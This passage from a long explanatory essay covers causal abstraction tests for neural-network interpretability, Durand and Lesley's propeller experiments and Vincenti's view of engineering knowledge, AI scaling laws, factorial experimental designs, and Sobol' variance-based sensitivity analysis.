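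However, the point about exhibiting dependences doesn't help with the microprocessor, because in that case the lower-level derivation exists in practice. The simulator computes the state of every transistor, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data for each second it runs, and it reproduces the games correctly. Woodward allows that a derivation can count as exhibited even if no human could follow it. The case for describing this chip by its instructions therefore rests on conditional irrelevance, meaning that once we know the instructions and the contents of the registers and memory, the exact voltages make no difference to what the program does.

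### Testing a higher-level description

Researchers can test whether a higher-level description is faithful to the level below it. The theory behind such tests is called causal abstraction. Paul Rubenstein and colleagues gave a general definition in 2017, Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern developed stricter versions in 2019, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues have applied the idea to neural networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the central condition as:

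τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the low-level model, H is the high-level model, and Lᵢ is the low-level model after an intervention i. "Run" computes the values of all a model's variables. The map τ translates low-level states into high-level ones, and ω translates each low-level intervention into a high-level one. The condition requires that running the low-level model after an intervention and translating the result gives the same answer as running the high-level model after the translated intervention.

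An engineer could raise a wire on the chip to 3 volts, let the circuit settle, and read the resulting voltages as 0s and 1s. The engineer could also set that wire to 1 in the logic diagram and work out what follows. If the logic diagram is a good abstraction, the two results agree for every wire and every permitted voltage.

*But where do the variables of my causal model come from*, a blog post explaining the work of Rubenstein and colleagues, uses cholesterol to show that high-level variables can cause problems. Suppose that one kind of cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease and another lowers it. The effect of raising a patient's total cholesterol then depends on which kind goes up. No single intervention on the total can match both cases, so a model that includes only the total isn't a good abstraction.

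Beckers and Halpern's stricter version also requires the low-level variables to fall into separate groups, one for each high-level variable. This makes it possible to locate each high-level variable in the system.

### An interchange intervention

Suppose a small neural network adds three numbers, x, y and z. A researcher suspects that it first adds x and y, and then adds z. The researcher also has a guess about which neurons hold x + y.

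To test this, the researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3), and it outputs 6. The researcher then runs it on (4, 5, 6) and records the activity of the chosen neurons, which should represent 4 + 5 = 9. Finally, the researcher runs it on (1, 2, 3) again but overwrites those neurons with the recorded activity. If the hypothesis is right, the output will be 9 + 3 = 12. This is an interchange intervention, which sets part of a system to the value it would have had with a different input.

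An output of 12 would rule out some rival hypotheses but not all. If the neurons held y + z instead, the recorded value would be 11, and the output would still be 1 + 11 = 12. Recording from a less regular input, such as (4, 6, 10), distinguishes these hypotheses.

| What the chosen neurons hold | Output with values from (4, 5, 6) | Output with values from (4, 6, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
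| y + z | 12 | 17 |
| x + z | 12 | 16 |
| x alone | 9 | 9 |
| The whole sum | 15 | 20 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

In practice, researchers try many pairs of inputs and report how often the output matches the prediction, a figure called the interchange intervention accuracy. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out that this single score does not show where a hypothesis fails. It proposes sorting inputs into groups according to whether swapping values between them gives the predicted output. Researchers can then see which kinds of input the hypothesis holds for, and use the failures to improve it.

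### Matching any network to any algorithm

The adding network was easy to test because the researcher could point to particular neurons. Trained networks usually spread each quantity over many neurons, and each neuron contributes to several quantities. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned to determine whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, so that the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. Researchers expected it to compute first whether each pair matched. They could not find separate groups of neurons that held these intermediate results, but they did find the results after a rotation, which redescribes a layer's activity as weighted combinations of its neurons.

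Researchers usually find such a map by training it, so they have to decide how flexible it may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on flexibility, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs it, under five assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be put in a list, even an infinite one, as all finite texts can;
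- different inputs always produce different internal states in every layer;
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output;
- the network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in the right order;
- the network gives the right answers.

These conditions are fairly mild. Researchers may credit the network with computation that the map performs. If each input leaves the network in a different state, a flexible enough map can recover the input from the state. It can then compute what the algorithm would output and select a new state that makes the remaining layers produce that answer.

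Sutter and colleagues' experiments suggest that this also happens in practice, even with networks that can't do the task. They gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", for which the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm they tested records the order in which the names appear, then uses it to choose one. With a flexible map, they matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models with random weights. They also matched it, less accurately, to two small trained models that had failed to learn the task.

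The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. In one experiment on judging pairs, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that begins by copying the first object, and even their flexible maps did no better than about 50%. A map can also fail outside its training data. The maps for the "Juana" task scored poorly when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Like Mira's memorised table of answers about the heated room, such a map may not help with a case that nobody included.

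### Replies and newer results

Geiger and colleagues accept the proof and grant that every such network implements every such algorithm in a minimal sense. They note that interventionists have little reason to object, since the map allows perfect control over every variable in the algorithm. But they deny that every match is a good explanation. People who explain a system usually want to know how it will handle new inputs or change with more training. A map that has little to do with how the network works is unlikely to help with either.

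This seems the right reply, because it tests a match on questions whose answers the map could not have learned in advance. Sutter and colleagues had also suggested requiring matches to hold beyond the training data. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would succeed on altered versions of a task. For example, a model that could tell whether a price lay between two others might be asked the same question with prices in Turkish lira. (A linear map, of which a rotation is a simple case, may stretch and combine directions of activity but not bend them.)

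Restricting researchers to linear maps would rule out the most contrived matches, but newer work shows that this restriction isn't enough. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, adds two-digit numbers. One natural hypothesis is that the model works out whether to carry a one, as children learn to do at school. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry, and 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If researchers found the carry inside the model and replaced its value in the first sum with its value from the second, the answer should fall from 91 to 81.

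Earlier researchers had failed to find the carry using rotations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues allowed a slightly more flexible map, which applied a rotation and then a further linear change to just two dimensions. The intervention now worked much more often. But when they examined those two dimensions, they found two unrelated directions. The model's activity along one differed between sums that needed a carry and sums that did not. Pushing the activity along the other raised or lowered the answer by ten. The map used the first to control the second, although nothing suggested that the model did so.

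The researchers then removed both dimensions from the model's activity. Its accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model was not using the original two dimensions to add, though not quite proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

The same kind of map even made it look as if a model used the gender of a sentence's subject to choose between "is" and "are", though English has no such rule and the model did not follow one. These results don't rule out a carry in the addition model, which might represent one in a way that linear maps can't find.

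Swapping the supposed carry changed the answer by another route, so it was not a true intervention on the carry. This matters for modifying the model safely. Someone could use the discovery to lower the model's answers by ten, but if they deleted the two dimensions to stop the model from carrying, it would still add almost perfectly.

### Several true descriptions of one model

More than one description of a system can pass an abstraction test. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) notes that even a two-variable model listing only a network's inputs and outputs counts as a causal abstraction of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that after we choose a level, there can still be several maps between the same low-level and high-level models.

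A claim to have found the one level at which an AI model works is therefore incomplete. Researchers need to say which outcomes and inputs their description covers, and how flexible a map they needed. They should also show that the description predicts something the map was not trained to produce, such as the model's answers to unfamiliar questions or the effect of removing the part they claim to have found. Two teams may then describe the same model at different levels without either being wrong.

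Engineers describe a computer at the level that suits what they want to change. Someone who wants to rewrite Donkey Kong can work with instructions, while someone who wants to run the chip at a lower voltage has to think about transistors. They can usually keep the two jobs separate because the chip's designers made sure that small changes in voltage would not affect the programs. Nobody designed a neural network's internal activity this way, so researchers have to find out which details they can safely ignore for each outcome.

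## Can engineers design from measurements without a theory?

Engineers have long used experiments to find out which details of a physical device matter, and have often designed well from the results without a theory that could have predicted them. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of technology, called this method parameter variation. The engineer changes the parameters of the device or its operating conditions, one after another, and records the device's performance each time.

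John Smeaton's study of waterwheels in the 1750s is an early case. He built a model wheel, varied the flow of water, its height and the load, and measured the work the wheel did. Writers then disagreed about whether a stream should push paddles at the bottom of a wheel or fill buckets at the top. Smeaton found that filling buckets gave about twice as much work from the same water falling the same distance. Millwrights could use this result without knowing why water wastes so much energy when it strikes a paddle.

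### Forty-eight wooden propellers

Vincenti's *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990) uses the aircraft propeller as an example of a device for which engineers lacked an adequate theory. A propeller blade is a twisted wing that moves forward as it spins, and in 1917 nobody could calculate its performance reliably. So William Durand and Everett Lesley of Stanford University began testing model propellers for the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the forerunner of NASA.

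Durand, in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers* (1917), describes the first 48 models. Each had two pine blades and was 36 inches across. They differed in five features:

- the pitch ratio, which was 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 (pitch is how far a propeller would advance in one turn if it cut through the air like a screw through wood, and the ratio is pitch divided by diameter);
- whether the pitch was uniform or varied along the blade;
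- the average width of the blade, which was 15% or 20% of the propeller's radius;
- the blade's outline, which was nearly straight or curved and tapering;
- the blade's rear face, which was flat or hollow.

Durand and Lesley made all 48 combinations (3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2). Statisticians call this a factorial design.

They ran each model in a wind tunnel at a range of speeds and measured the wind speed, the rate of turning, the thrust, the torque and the density of the air. To measure torque, they put a spring in the shaft between two discs. Each disc carried an electrical contact, and when the two contacts passed their brushes at the same instant, a telephone receiver clicked. Under load the spring twisted and the clicking stopped. The experimenter then moved one brush around until the clicking resumed, and measured the twist by how far the brush had moved.

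### From a model to an aircraft

To use the results, a designer had to scale them up from a three-foot model to a full-size propeller. Durand relied on the law of similitude, which states when two bodies of the same shape but different sizes will behave alike.

Durand listed fifteen factors that might affect a propeller, including the finish of its blades and the viscosity of the air. Many of these are the same for a model and a full-size propeller if the two have the same shape and finish. Dimensional analysis, which relies on the two sides of an equation having the same units, combines the rest into five ratios. But in air, all five can match only if the two propellers are the same size and run at the same speed, so a smaller model can't match them all. To match the effects of viscosity alone, a model one-third of full size would need a wind three times as fast.

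So Durand left some ratios out. He judged that viscosity mattered little in such turbulent air, and that experiments had shown only small effects from the bending of the blades and the compressibility of the air. That left one ratio, V/ND, where V is the speed through the air, N is the number of turns per second and D is the diameter. It gives the distance the propeller advances in one turn, measured in diameters. For propellers of the same shape, the thrust T is then

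T = c × ρD²V²

where ρ is the density of the air and c depends only on V/ND. This saved a great deal of work. Testing one shape at ten wind speeds, ten rates of turning and ten diameters would take 1,000 runs, but with this law a single curve of c against V/ND covers them all.

In Durand's worked example, an 8-foot propeller of the same shape as model No. 1 turns 20 times a second on an aircraft flying at 72 mph, or 105.6 feet per second, at an altitude of 3,000 feet. V/ND is 105.6/(20 × 8) = 0.66. At that value, the chart for model No. 1 gives c = 0.00685 in Durand's units. The air weighs 0.071 pounds per cubic foot, so the thrust is 0.00685 × 0.071 × 8² × 105.6² = 347 pounds. Using the torque from a second curve, the designer can calculate that the propeller needs about 90 horsepower and turns 74% of it into useful work.

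The charts also helped designers choose a shape. These are efficiencies from Durand and Lesley (1919), in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers, II*, for three propellers that differ only in pitch:

| Pitch ratio | V/ND = 0.4 | V/ND = 0.6 | V/ND = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 59% | not given |
| 0.7 | 62% | 75% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 73% | 79% |

The best pitch is different in each column, so a designer first had to know how fast the aircraft would fly and how fast its engine would turn.

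The 1919 figures replaced some of those from 1917. While testing 16 new models, Lesley had noticed that friction in the apparatus changed slightly as it ran. He retested the old models and found that some of their maximum efficiencies had been wrong by 1 to 3%, which was enough to reverse one general conclusion. In 1917 the propellers with uniform pitch had seemed slightly more efficient than those with varying pitch, but in the retests they were usually slightly less efficient. However, four of the new models had a pitch ratio of 1.1, outside the original range, and they behaved as Lesley had expected from the earlier results.

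Durand had warned that reasoning alone could not justify leaving out so many factors, and that the law of similitude needed testing against full-size propellers. In 1924, Lesley oversaw flights with five propellers, each just over 8 feet across, on a Vought VE-7 aircraft. At Stanford, Durand tested models of the same propellers. He hung a model of the aircraft behind them on wires, because an aircraft's body slows the air passing through its propeller.

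Durand and Lesley (1926), in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight with Wind Tunnel Model*, report that propeller efficiencies in flight were close to those in the model tests. Thrust and power absorbed were both 6 to 10% higher in flight, and about 8% higher on average. Because efficiency depends on thrust divided by power, these differences largely cancelled out.

Durand and Lesley thought the gap was too consistent to be accidental, but their flight measurements were indirect. They inferred thrust from the aircraft's drag and its angle of climb, and power from tests of the engine on the ground. The engine seems to have lost about 3.5% of its power during the work. A few later model tests also gave somewhat higher thrust, which narrowed the gap. The models were therefore a good guide to which propeller was more efficient, but a designer matching a propeller to an engine had to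 allow for an error of several per cent.

### Comparing the measurements with a theory

By this time engineers did have a theory of propellers, the airfoil theory. It divides a blade into short slices, treats each slice as a small wing, and adds up the forces on them. In *Comparison of Model Propeller Tests with Airfoil Theory* (1925), Durand and Lesley tried the simplest version on 80 of their model propellers. The California Institute of Technology tested 48 small wings shaped like slices of the blades, and Durand and Lesley put the results into the theory's equations. They did not correct for complications such as the air speeding up before it reaches the propeller, because there was no generally accepted way to calculate the corrections. They hoped the errors would follow a pattern, so that one simple adjustment could remove them.

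Of about 300 calculated values for power in the normal working range, 153 were too low and 147 were too high. The average error was 7.6% for power and 3.2 percentage points for efficiency. The errors showed some regularities, such as a tendency to overestimate the power of wide blades, but Durand and Lesley found them "too capriciously distributed" for the simple theory to give more than rough estimates.

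The error may have come mainly from the wing measurements rather than the equations. Using a second laboratory's tests of some of the same small wings at the same wind speed changed the calculated power by about 7.5%, almost as much as the average error. At low speeds, air could flow past one of these wings in more than one pattern, and the forces on the wing jumped when the pattern changed. A designer who used the theory still depended on measurements of wings, and in this case those were less reliable than measurements of whole propellers.

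In *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests*, Max Munk (1924) looked for a pattern in the data instead. For each propeller, he plotted the speed of the air stream behind it against the speed of its blade tips, both as multiples of the flight speed. Within the range that matters in flight, the plot was a straight line. Its slope depended mainly on the effective width of the blades, and its position on their effective pitch. A designer could estimate both for a new propeller of a similar type and calculate its performance without carving a model.

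Munk's line summarised many measurements, and he chose which quantities to plot from the physical idea that a propeller produces thrust by pushing air backwards. The Stanford programme also used theory. Durand and Lesley could not calculate a propeller's thrust, but they used dimensional analysis to choose which combination of variables to plot it against.

### What the charts could not do

Within the tested range, designers could rely on the charts to predict the effects of changing pitch, blade width and speed. But the charts didn't show where that range ended. Suppose the aircraft in Durand's example flies twice as fast and its propeller turns twice as fast. V/ND is still 0.66, so a designer using the chart would predict the same 74% efficiency and four times the thrust. But the blade tips are now moving at about 1,000 feet per second, close to the speed of sound, where shock waves can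 form on the blades and waste much of the engine's power. The designer would find no warning of this on the chart, but would find one in Durand's derivation, where he names compressibility as one of the factors he left out.

The charts were also little help with designs outside the family. All 48 models had two blades, so a designer could not use the charts to predict the effect of adding a third. The airfoil theory could give a first estimate by adding up the forces on three blades instead of two.

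Vincenti nonetheless considered the results of parameter variation to be real engineering knowledge, not a stopgap until a theory arrives. *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (Vincenti, 2001) argues that science aims at knowledge, whereas engineering as a whole aims at practice, such as designing and making things. Judged by that aim, a chart that lets people choose a good propeller is a success even if nobody can derive it from the laws of physics.

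Vincenti also tested a theory that would have misled designers. In 1946, Allen Puckett published calculations suggesting that a triangular supersonic wing would have much less drag if its thickest part were moved far enough forward. Vincenti and his colleagues tested two such wings, one thickest 20% of the way back and the other 50%. The first should have had less drag, but it had more.

Puckett's theory left out friction. To see whether friction was responsible, Vincenti's team coated the wings with a liquid that dries faster where the airflow is turbulent. They found smooth flow over about three quarters of the second wing but only a quarter of the first. Turbulent air causes more friction. Moving the thickest part forward had reduced one kind of drag in the calculations but increased the drag from friction. A theory can therefore have an unmarked limit too, although here the theory's pressure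 calculations helped the team explain why the flow had become turbulent.

I think Vincenti is right that the charts were knowledge, and that designers could use them safely for propellers like those tested. His argument gives less support for changing a design in a way the experimenters never tried. A designer who does that needs some idea of what the measurements depended on, though it can fall well short of a full theory.

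### Scaling laws for AI training

Developers of large AI models also rely on fitted curves. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Loss tends to fall smoothly as developers use more computation, and a formula fitted to this relationship is called a scaling law. Developers can train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses, and use it to plan a model too expensive to train twice. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the curves' shape but have not agreed on one.

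A common form is

L = E + A/Cᵇ

where L is the loss, C is the amount of computation, and E, A and b are numbers chosen to fit the data. E is the loss that would remain however much computation the developer used. For a simple example with invented figures, let E be 0, b be 0.05 and the loss start at 1. Each time the developer quadruples the computation, the loss falls by about 7%. If the developer does this every year, the loss falls by 0.067 in the first year but only 0.054 in the fourth, because 7% of a smaller number is less. Steady growth in computation should therefore bring smaller and smaller improvements.

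In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of how well its successive base models predicted the company's own code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures the same month in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. It calculated that the models' loss on this code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

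Extra computation alone is an unlikely explanation. In the invented example, the loss fell by an average of 0.06 a year over four years. To make it fall seven times as fast in the fifth year, the developer would need about 13 million times as much computation as in the fourth. A change in something that must stay the same for the curve to hold, such as the training method or the data, is much more plausible.

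The older scaling laws may still be right about the models they were fitted to. A scaling law describes the effect of more computation when developers train in a particular way. The training method is a background condition, and the law may fail if a change in method takes it outside its range of invariance. A company's successive models usually differ in method as well as in computation, so a line drawn through their losses mixes the two effects. Someone who had extended the line from 2022–2025 to plan for 2026 would have badly underestimated the improvement, and could not have known this from the earlier figures.

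They could not predict progress in 2027 by fitting a new line to the 2026 figures either. Suppose a better method makes every unit of computation ten times as effective. In the invented example, this would lower the loss by 11% once, and progress would then return to its old rate. If better methods keep arriving, the loss could keep falling rapidly. OpenAI's post says that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. But a few months of rapid improvement could be either the start of such an avalanche or the effect of a single advance.

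Developers could learn more by varying the method too. They could train small models of several sizes with the old method and the new one, and test them all on the same text. If the new method helps as much as multiplying computation by the same factor at every size, it is probably a one-time improvement. If its advantage grows with size, larger models should benefit more, at least within the range tested. Developers could not infer much from either result about methods nobody has invented yet, or about how the models will behave when people use them, since the tests measure only how well the models predict text.

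## How can many dependences be mapped at once?

An experiment can change two factors together, such as a model's size and its training method. Students often learn instead to change only one thing at a time. According to the course notes *Multi-Factor Experiments*, people sometimes treat this as a rule of science so that they can be certain what caused any difference.

Suppose a chemical process yields 60 kg a batch, and an engineer can raise the temperature (A), the amount of catalyst (B), or both:

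| | Normal catalyst | Extra catalyst |
|---|---|---|
| Normal temperature | 60 kg | 59 kg |
| Raised temperature | 58 kg | 80 kg |

Testing one factor at a time, the engineer raises the temperature, and the yield falls from 60 kg to 58 kg. The engineer turns the temperature back down and adds extra catalyst, which gives 59 kg, and concludes that the original settings were best. Both measurements are correct, and they would be enough for someone who meant to change only one setting. But adding the two losses predicts a yield of 57 kg when both settings are changed together, and the actual yield is 80 kg.

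Someone who runs all four combinations can calculate each factor's main effect, which is its average effect over the settings of the other factor:

A: (58 + 80)/2 - (60 + 59)/2 = 9.5 kg

B: (59 + 80)/2 - (60 + 58)/2 = 10.5 kg

The interaction is half the difference between the effect of A with extra catalyst and its effect without:

A and B: [(80 - 59) - (58 - 60)]/2 = 11.5 kg

The interaction is larger than either main effect, so the main effects alone are a poor guide. Raising the temperature adds 9.5 kg on average, but it adds 21 kg with extra catalyst and subtracts 2 kg without it.

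### Factorial designs

A full factorial design includes every combination of the chosen settings, as Durand and Lesley's first propeller tests did. The statistician Ronald Fisher developed designs with two settings per factor while working in agriculture, where an experiment could take a year. They reveal interactions and save work compared with changing one factor at a time. In a three-factor example from the software company Stat-Ease, the factorial design has eight runs. Each factor is high in four of them and low in the other four, so every run provides information about all three factors. Getting four runs at each setting by changing one factor at a time takes 16 runs, four at the baseline and four more for each factor.

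The order of the runs matters too. If the equipment works better as it warms up, and the engineer makes all the low-temperature batches first, the improvement from the warm equipment will look like an effect of the higher temperature. JMP's *Design of Experiments* advises running the combinations in random order to average out the effects of such unnoticed variables. Randomisation serves the same purpose as the condition that an intervention must not result from something that separately affects the outcome.

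Each extra two-level factor doubles the number of runs in a full factorial design, so eight factors need 256. ReliaWiki's *Two Level Fractional Factorial Designs* points out that these runs provide information about only 8 main effects and 28 two-factor interactions. Most of the remaining information concerns interactions among three or more factors, which are usually small. Engineers therefore often run a fractional factorial design, a carefully chosen part of the full one.

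The saving has a price. Suppose the engineer also wants to test the stirring speed (C), which in fact has no effect on the yield. A full design would have eight runs, but the engineer does only these four:

| Temperature (A) | Catalyst (B) | Stirring (C) | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Fast | 60 kg |
| Raised | Normal | Slow | 58 kg |
| Normal | Extra | Slow | 59 kg |
| Raised | Extra | Fast | 80 kg |

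Fast stirring seems to add (60 + 80)/2 - (58 + 59)/2 = 11.5 kg, but this is really the interaction between temperature and catalyst. The engineer stirred fast only when both were normal or both were raised, so no analysis of these four results can separate the two explanations. Statisticians call the two effects confounded. In the other four combinations, fast stirring would seem to reduce the yield by 11.5 kg, and averaging the two estimates would give the correct effect, zero.

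How much a design confounds depends on how many runs it uses. *Fractional factorial designs* describes an experiment on making springs that tested five factors in 16 runs instead of 32. The experiment could not distinguish the interaction between heating temperature and heating time from the interaction between two later steps, but it did not confound any main effect with an interaction between two factors. A design in MathWorks' *Fractional Factorial Designs* tests seven factors in eight runs, and confounds the main effects with interactions between two factors. That design could help find a few promising factors to study further, but changing a process based on those eight runs alone would be risky.

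If the aim is only to find a better setting, changing one factor at a time can work well. In the adaptive version, the experimenter keeps each change that helps before trying the next. In *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer used data from 27 full factorial experiments to simulate this method and compare it with orthogonal arrays, a family of designs that includes many fractional ones. Frey and Jugulum (2003) examined five engineering cases to explain why the one-at-a-time method sometimes gives better results on average. Success can depend on where the experimenter starts. An engineer whose process already used extra catalyst would reach the 80 kg yield by raising the temperature, but one who started from the original settings would stay at 60 kg. Neither would have learned how the yield depends on both factors.

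### Splitting up the variance

Engineers often experiment on a computer model whose inputs can each take any value within a range. Changing one input at a time leaves most combinations untried. In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) represent the possible combinations of three inputs as a cube. An analyst who varies one input at a time from the centre stays inside the largest sphere that fits in the cube, and the sphere takes up about half of the cube's volume. With ten inputs, the corresponding sphere takes up only 0.25% of the space.

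Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together and works out how much of the variation in the output comes from each. It usually measures variation by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, begins by splitting the output into parts. For two inputs:

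f(x1, x2) = f0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + f12(x1, x2)

Here f0 is the mean output. The part f1 is the average output at a given value of x1 minus f0, and f2 is the same for x2. The remainder, f12, represents the interaction between x1 and x2.

If each factor in the chemical process is equally likely to be normal or raised, independently of the other, the mean yield is 64.25 kg. Raising temperature moves the average 4.75 kg above this mean, and raising catalyst moves it 5.25 kg above; normal settings move it below by the same amounts. The remainder is +5.75 kg when both factors are normal or both are raised, and -5.75 kg otherwise. With both raised, the yield is 64.25 + 4.75 + 5.25 + 5.75 = 80 kg.

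To get the variance, we square the sum of the last three parts and average over all the combinations. The products of different parts average to zero. For example, at either temperature the remainder is positive as often as it is negative, so its product with the temperature part cancels out. Only the squares are left:

Variance = 4.75² + 5.25² + 5.75² ≈ 83.2

Temperature alone therefore accounts for 27% of the variance, catalyst alone for 33%, and their interaction for 40%. With more inputs, the variance splits in the same way into a part for each input, each pair, each group of three and so on, as long as the inputs are independent.

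The number of parts grows quickly. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2022), in *sensobol*, note that a model with ten inputs has 1,023 of them. Analysts therefore usually calculate just two numbers per input, known as Sobol' indices:

- The first-order index Sᵢ is the share of the variance due to input i alone. It equals Var(E[Y | Xᵢ])/Var(Y), where E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average output at a given value of that input.
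- The total index Tᵢ also includes every interaction that involves input i. It equals the average variance that remains when all the *other* inputs are fixed, divided by Var(Y).

For temperature, the first-order index is 0.27 and the total index is 0.67. For catalyst they are 0.33 and 0.73. The total indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction.

The two indices suit different decisions. A high first-order index means measuring an input more precisely should make the prediction much less uncertain. A total index close to zero means the analyst can fix the input at any value in its range with very little effect on the prediction.

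### How to estimate the indices

For most models nobody can calculate the averages exactly, so analysts estimate them by sampling. For a model with k inputs, a common procedure is:

1. Fill two tables, P and Q, with random input values. Each table has N rows and a column for each input.
2. For each input i, make another table Pᵢ by copying P and replacing column i with the same column from Q.
3. Run the model on every row of every table.

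A row of P and the matching row of Pᵢ differ only in input i, so any difference between their outputs is due to that input. Half the average squared difference, divided by the total variance, estimates Tᵢ. A row of Q and the matching row of Pᵢ share only input i, so if their outputs tend to be high or low together, that input must be responsible. To estimate Sᵢ, the analyst multiplies each output from Q by the difference between the outputs from Pᵢ and P, averages the products, and divides by the total variance.

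This takes N(k + 2) runs. Ten inputs and 1,000 rows require 12,000 runs, or more than eight days for a model that needs a minute per run. One way to save time is to fit a faster approximation, called a surrogate, and sample from that instead, as *Structured Neural Chaos* (2026) discusses. The indices then describe the surrogate, so they omit any interaction it misses. Other methods estimate indices from existing runs. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) includes test problems with 1,000 inputs.

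### The Ishigami function

Researchers often test these methods on the Ishigami function:

Y = sin x1 + 7 sin² x2 + 0.1 x3⁴ sin x1

Each input is independent and equally likely to be anywhere between -π and π. An analyst who starts with every input at zero and moves one at a time to either end of its range gets Y = 0 every time, and might conclude that none of the inputs matters. The Sobol' indices give a very different picture:

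| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| x2 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| x3 | 0 | 0.24 |

The indices for x2 are equal because it takes part in no interaction. To see what x3 does, we can rewrite the function as

Y = (1 + 0.1 x3⁴) sin x1 + 7 sin² x2

The input x3 scales sin x1, multiplying it by 1 at x3 = 0 and by about 10.7 at x3 = π. Because sin x1 is negative as often as it is positive, a larger multiplier makes high outputs higher and low outputs lower without changing the average. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) shows this on a scatter plot, where the average output stays flat as x3 changes. The first-order index of x3 depends only on how that average changes, so it is zero.

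The exact figures come from three variances: 3.37 from the interaction between x1 and x3, 4.35 from x1 alone, and 6.13 from x2, for a total of about 13.84. The total index for x3 is 3.37 divided by 13.84, or 0.24. The total index for x1 also includes the variance from x1 alone, so it is 3.37 plus 4.35, divided by 13.84, or 0.56.

Someone who relied on first-order indices might fix x3 at zero. The model's output would then never exceed 8, although the full function can reach 17.7. If Y were the load on a beam, a designer using that model would make the beam far too weak.

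### What the indices leave out

A sensitivity index depends on the input ranges the analyst chooses. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, note that global methods generally require a probability distribution over the inputs. *AVaN Pack* (2019) analyzes the Ishigami function with inputs from -π/10 to π/10 instead of -π to π. On these narrower ranges, x1 and x2 account for about 45% and 55% of the variance, and even the total index of x3 is practically zero. An engineer who tested x3 only on the narrow range would not learn how it affects the output on the wide one.

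The indices also show how much an input matters but not the direction of its effect. For example, if only one input affects the output, both of its indices are 1 whether raising it by one unit always raises the output by one unit or always lowers it by one unit. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, recommend plotting the results as well, because the shape of a relationship can matter as much as its strength. For someone planning a change, a Sobol' index is most useful for choosing which what-if questions to ask, since it does not answer any particular one.

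Correlated inputs cause another problem, because the variance no longer splits into separate parts. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) applied an existing method to a version of the Ishigami function with two correlated inputs, and the indices added up to more than 1. In weather records, a barometer reading could have a high first-order index for storms, although it does not cause them.

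Finally, the analysis describes the model, which may be wrong. Sam's simulator of the heated room had no input for the tenant's computers, so no analysis of it could have shown that they matter. Saltelli and colleagues warn that even an apparently perfect sensitivity analysis does not rule out this kind of error.

### How analysts use these methods in practice

Saltelli and colleagues examined how well researchers carry out sensitivity analyses of models. They took the twenty most cited papers on the subject from 2012 to 2017 in each of 19 fields and kept 280 after removing duplicates and unsuitable papers. About 41% used a global method and 34% changed one input at a time. The other 25% had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis.

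The review found that up to 65% of the papers used inadequate methods. According to its 2017 preprint, researchers in 57 papers had changed one input at a time in a model that was clearly nonlinear. In another 125, either the method or the linearity of the model was unclear. The 65% figure counts both groups as flawed. The 57 clear cases make up 20% of the total, which is a safer estimate of the share of analyses that were wrong.

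Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why researchers prefer to change one input at a time. The results are easy to interpret, and many researchers have never learned the alternatives. Changing many inputs together is also more likely to crash the model, although the crashes help to expose its errors. An honest analysis may also show that the prediction is too uncertain to be much use to the client.

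Newer evidence from one field is no more encouraging. Kozlova and Yeomans reviewed 131 papers on real options, a method of valuing the freedom to delay, expand or abandon an investment. They chose only papers that mentioned sensitivity analysis in the title, abstract or keywords, yet 66% changed one input at a time and only four used a global method.

### From variance to causes

In a computer model, the analyst sets each input independently, so each change is an intervention, and a high total index for an input shows that the model's output really depends on it. A high index calculated from data on a system that nobody controlled may not show this. *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (2024) observes that researchers have so far studied sensitivity indices mainly as measures of association.

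*Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance* (Gao and Zhao, 2024) extends the total index to causal questions. It begins with the heritability of traits such as height, comparing a person with an imagined twin who grows up in exactly the same environment but has a fresh random set of genes. The more the two differ in the trait on average, the more genes matter. This is the same comparison as between a row of P and a row of Pᵢ, with genes as input i.

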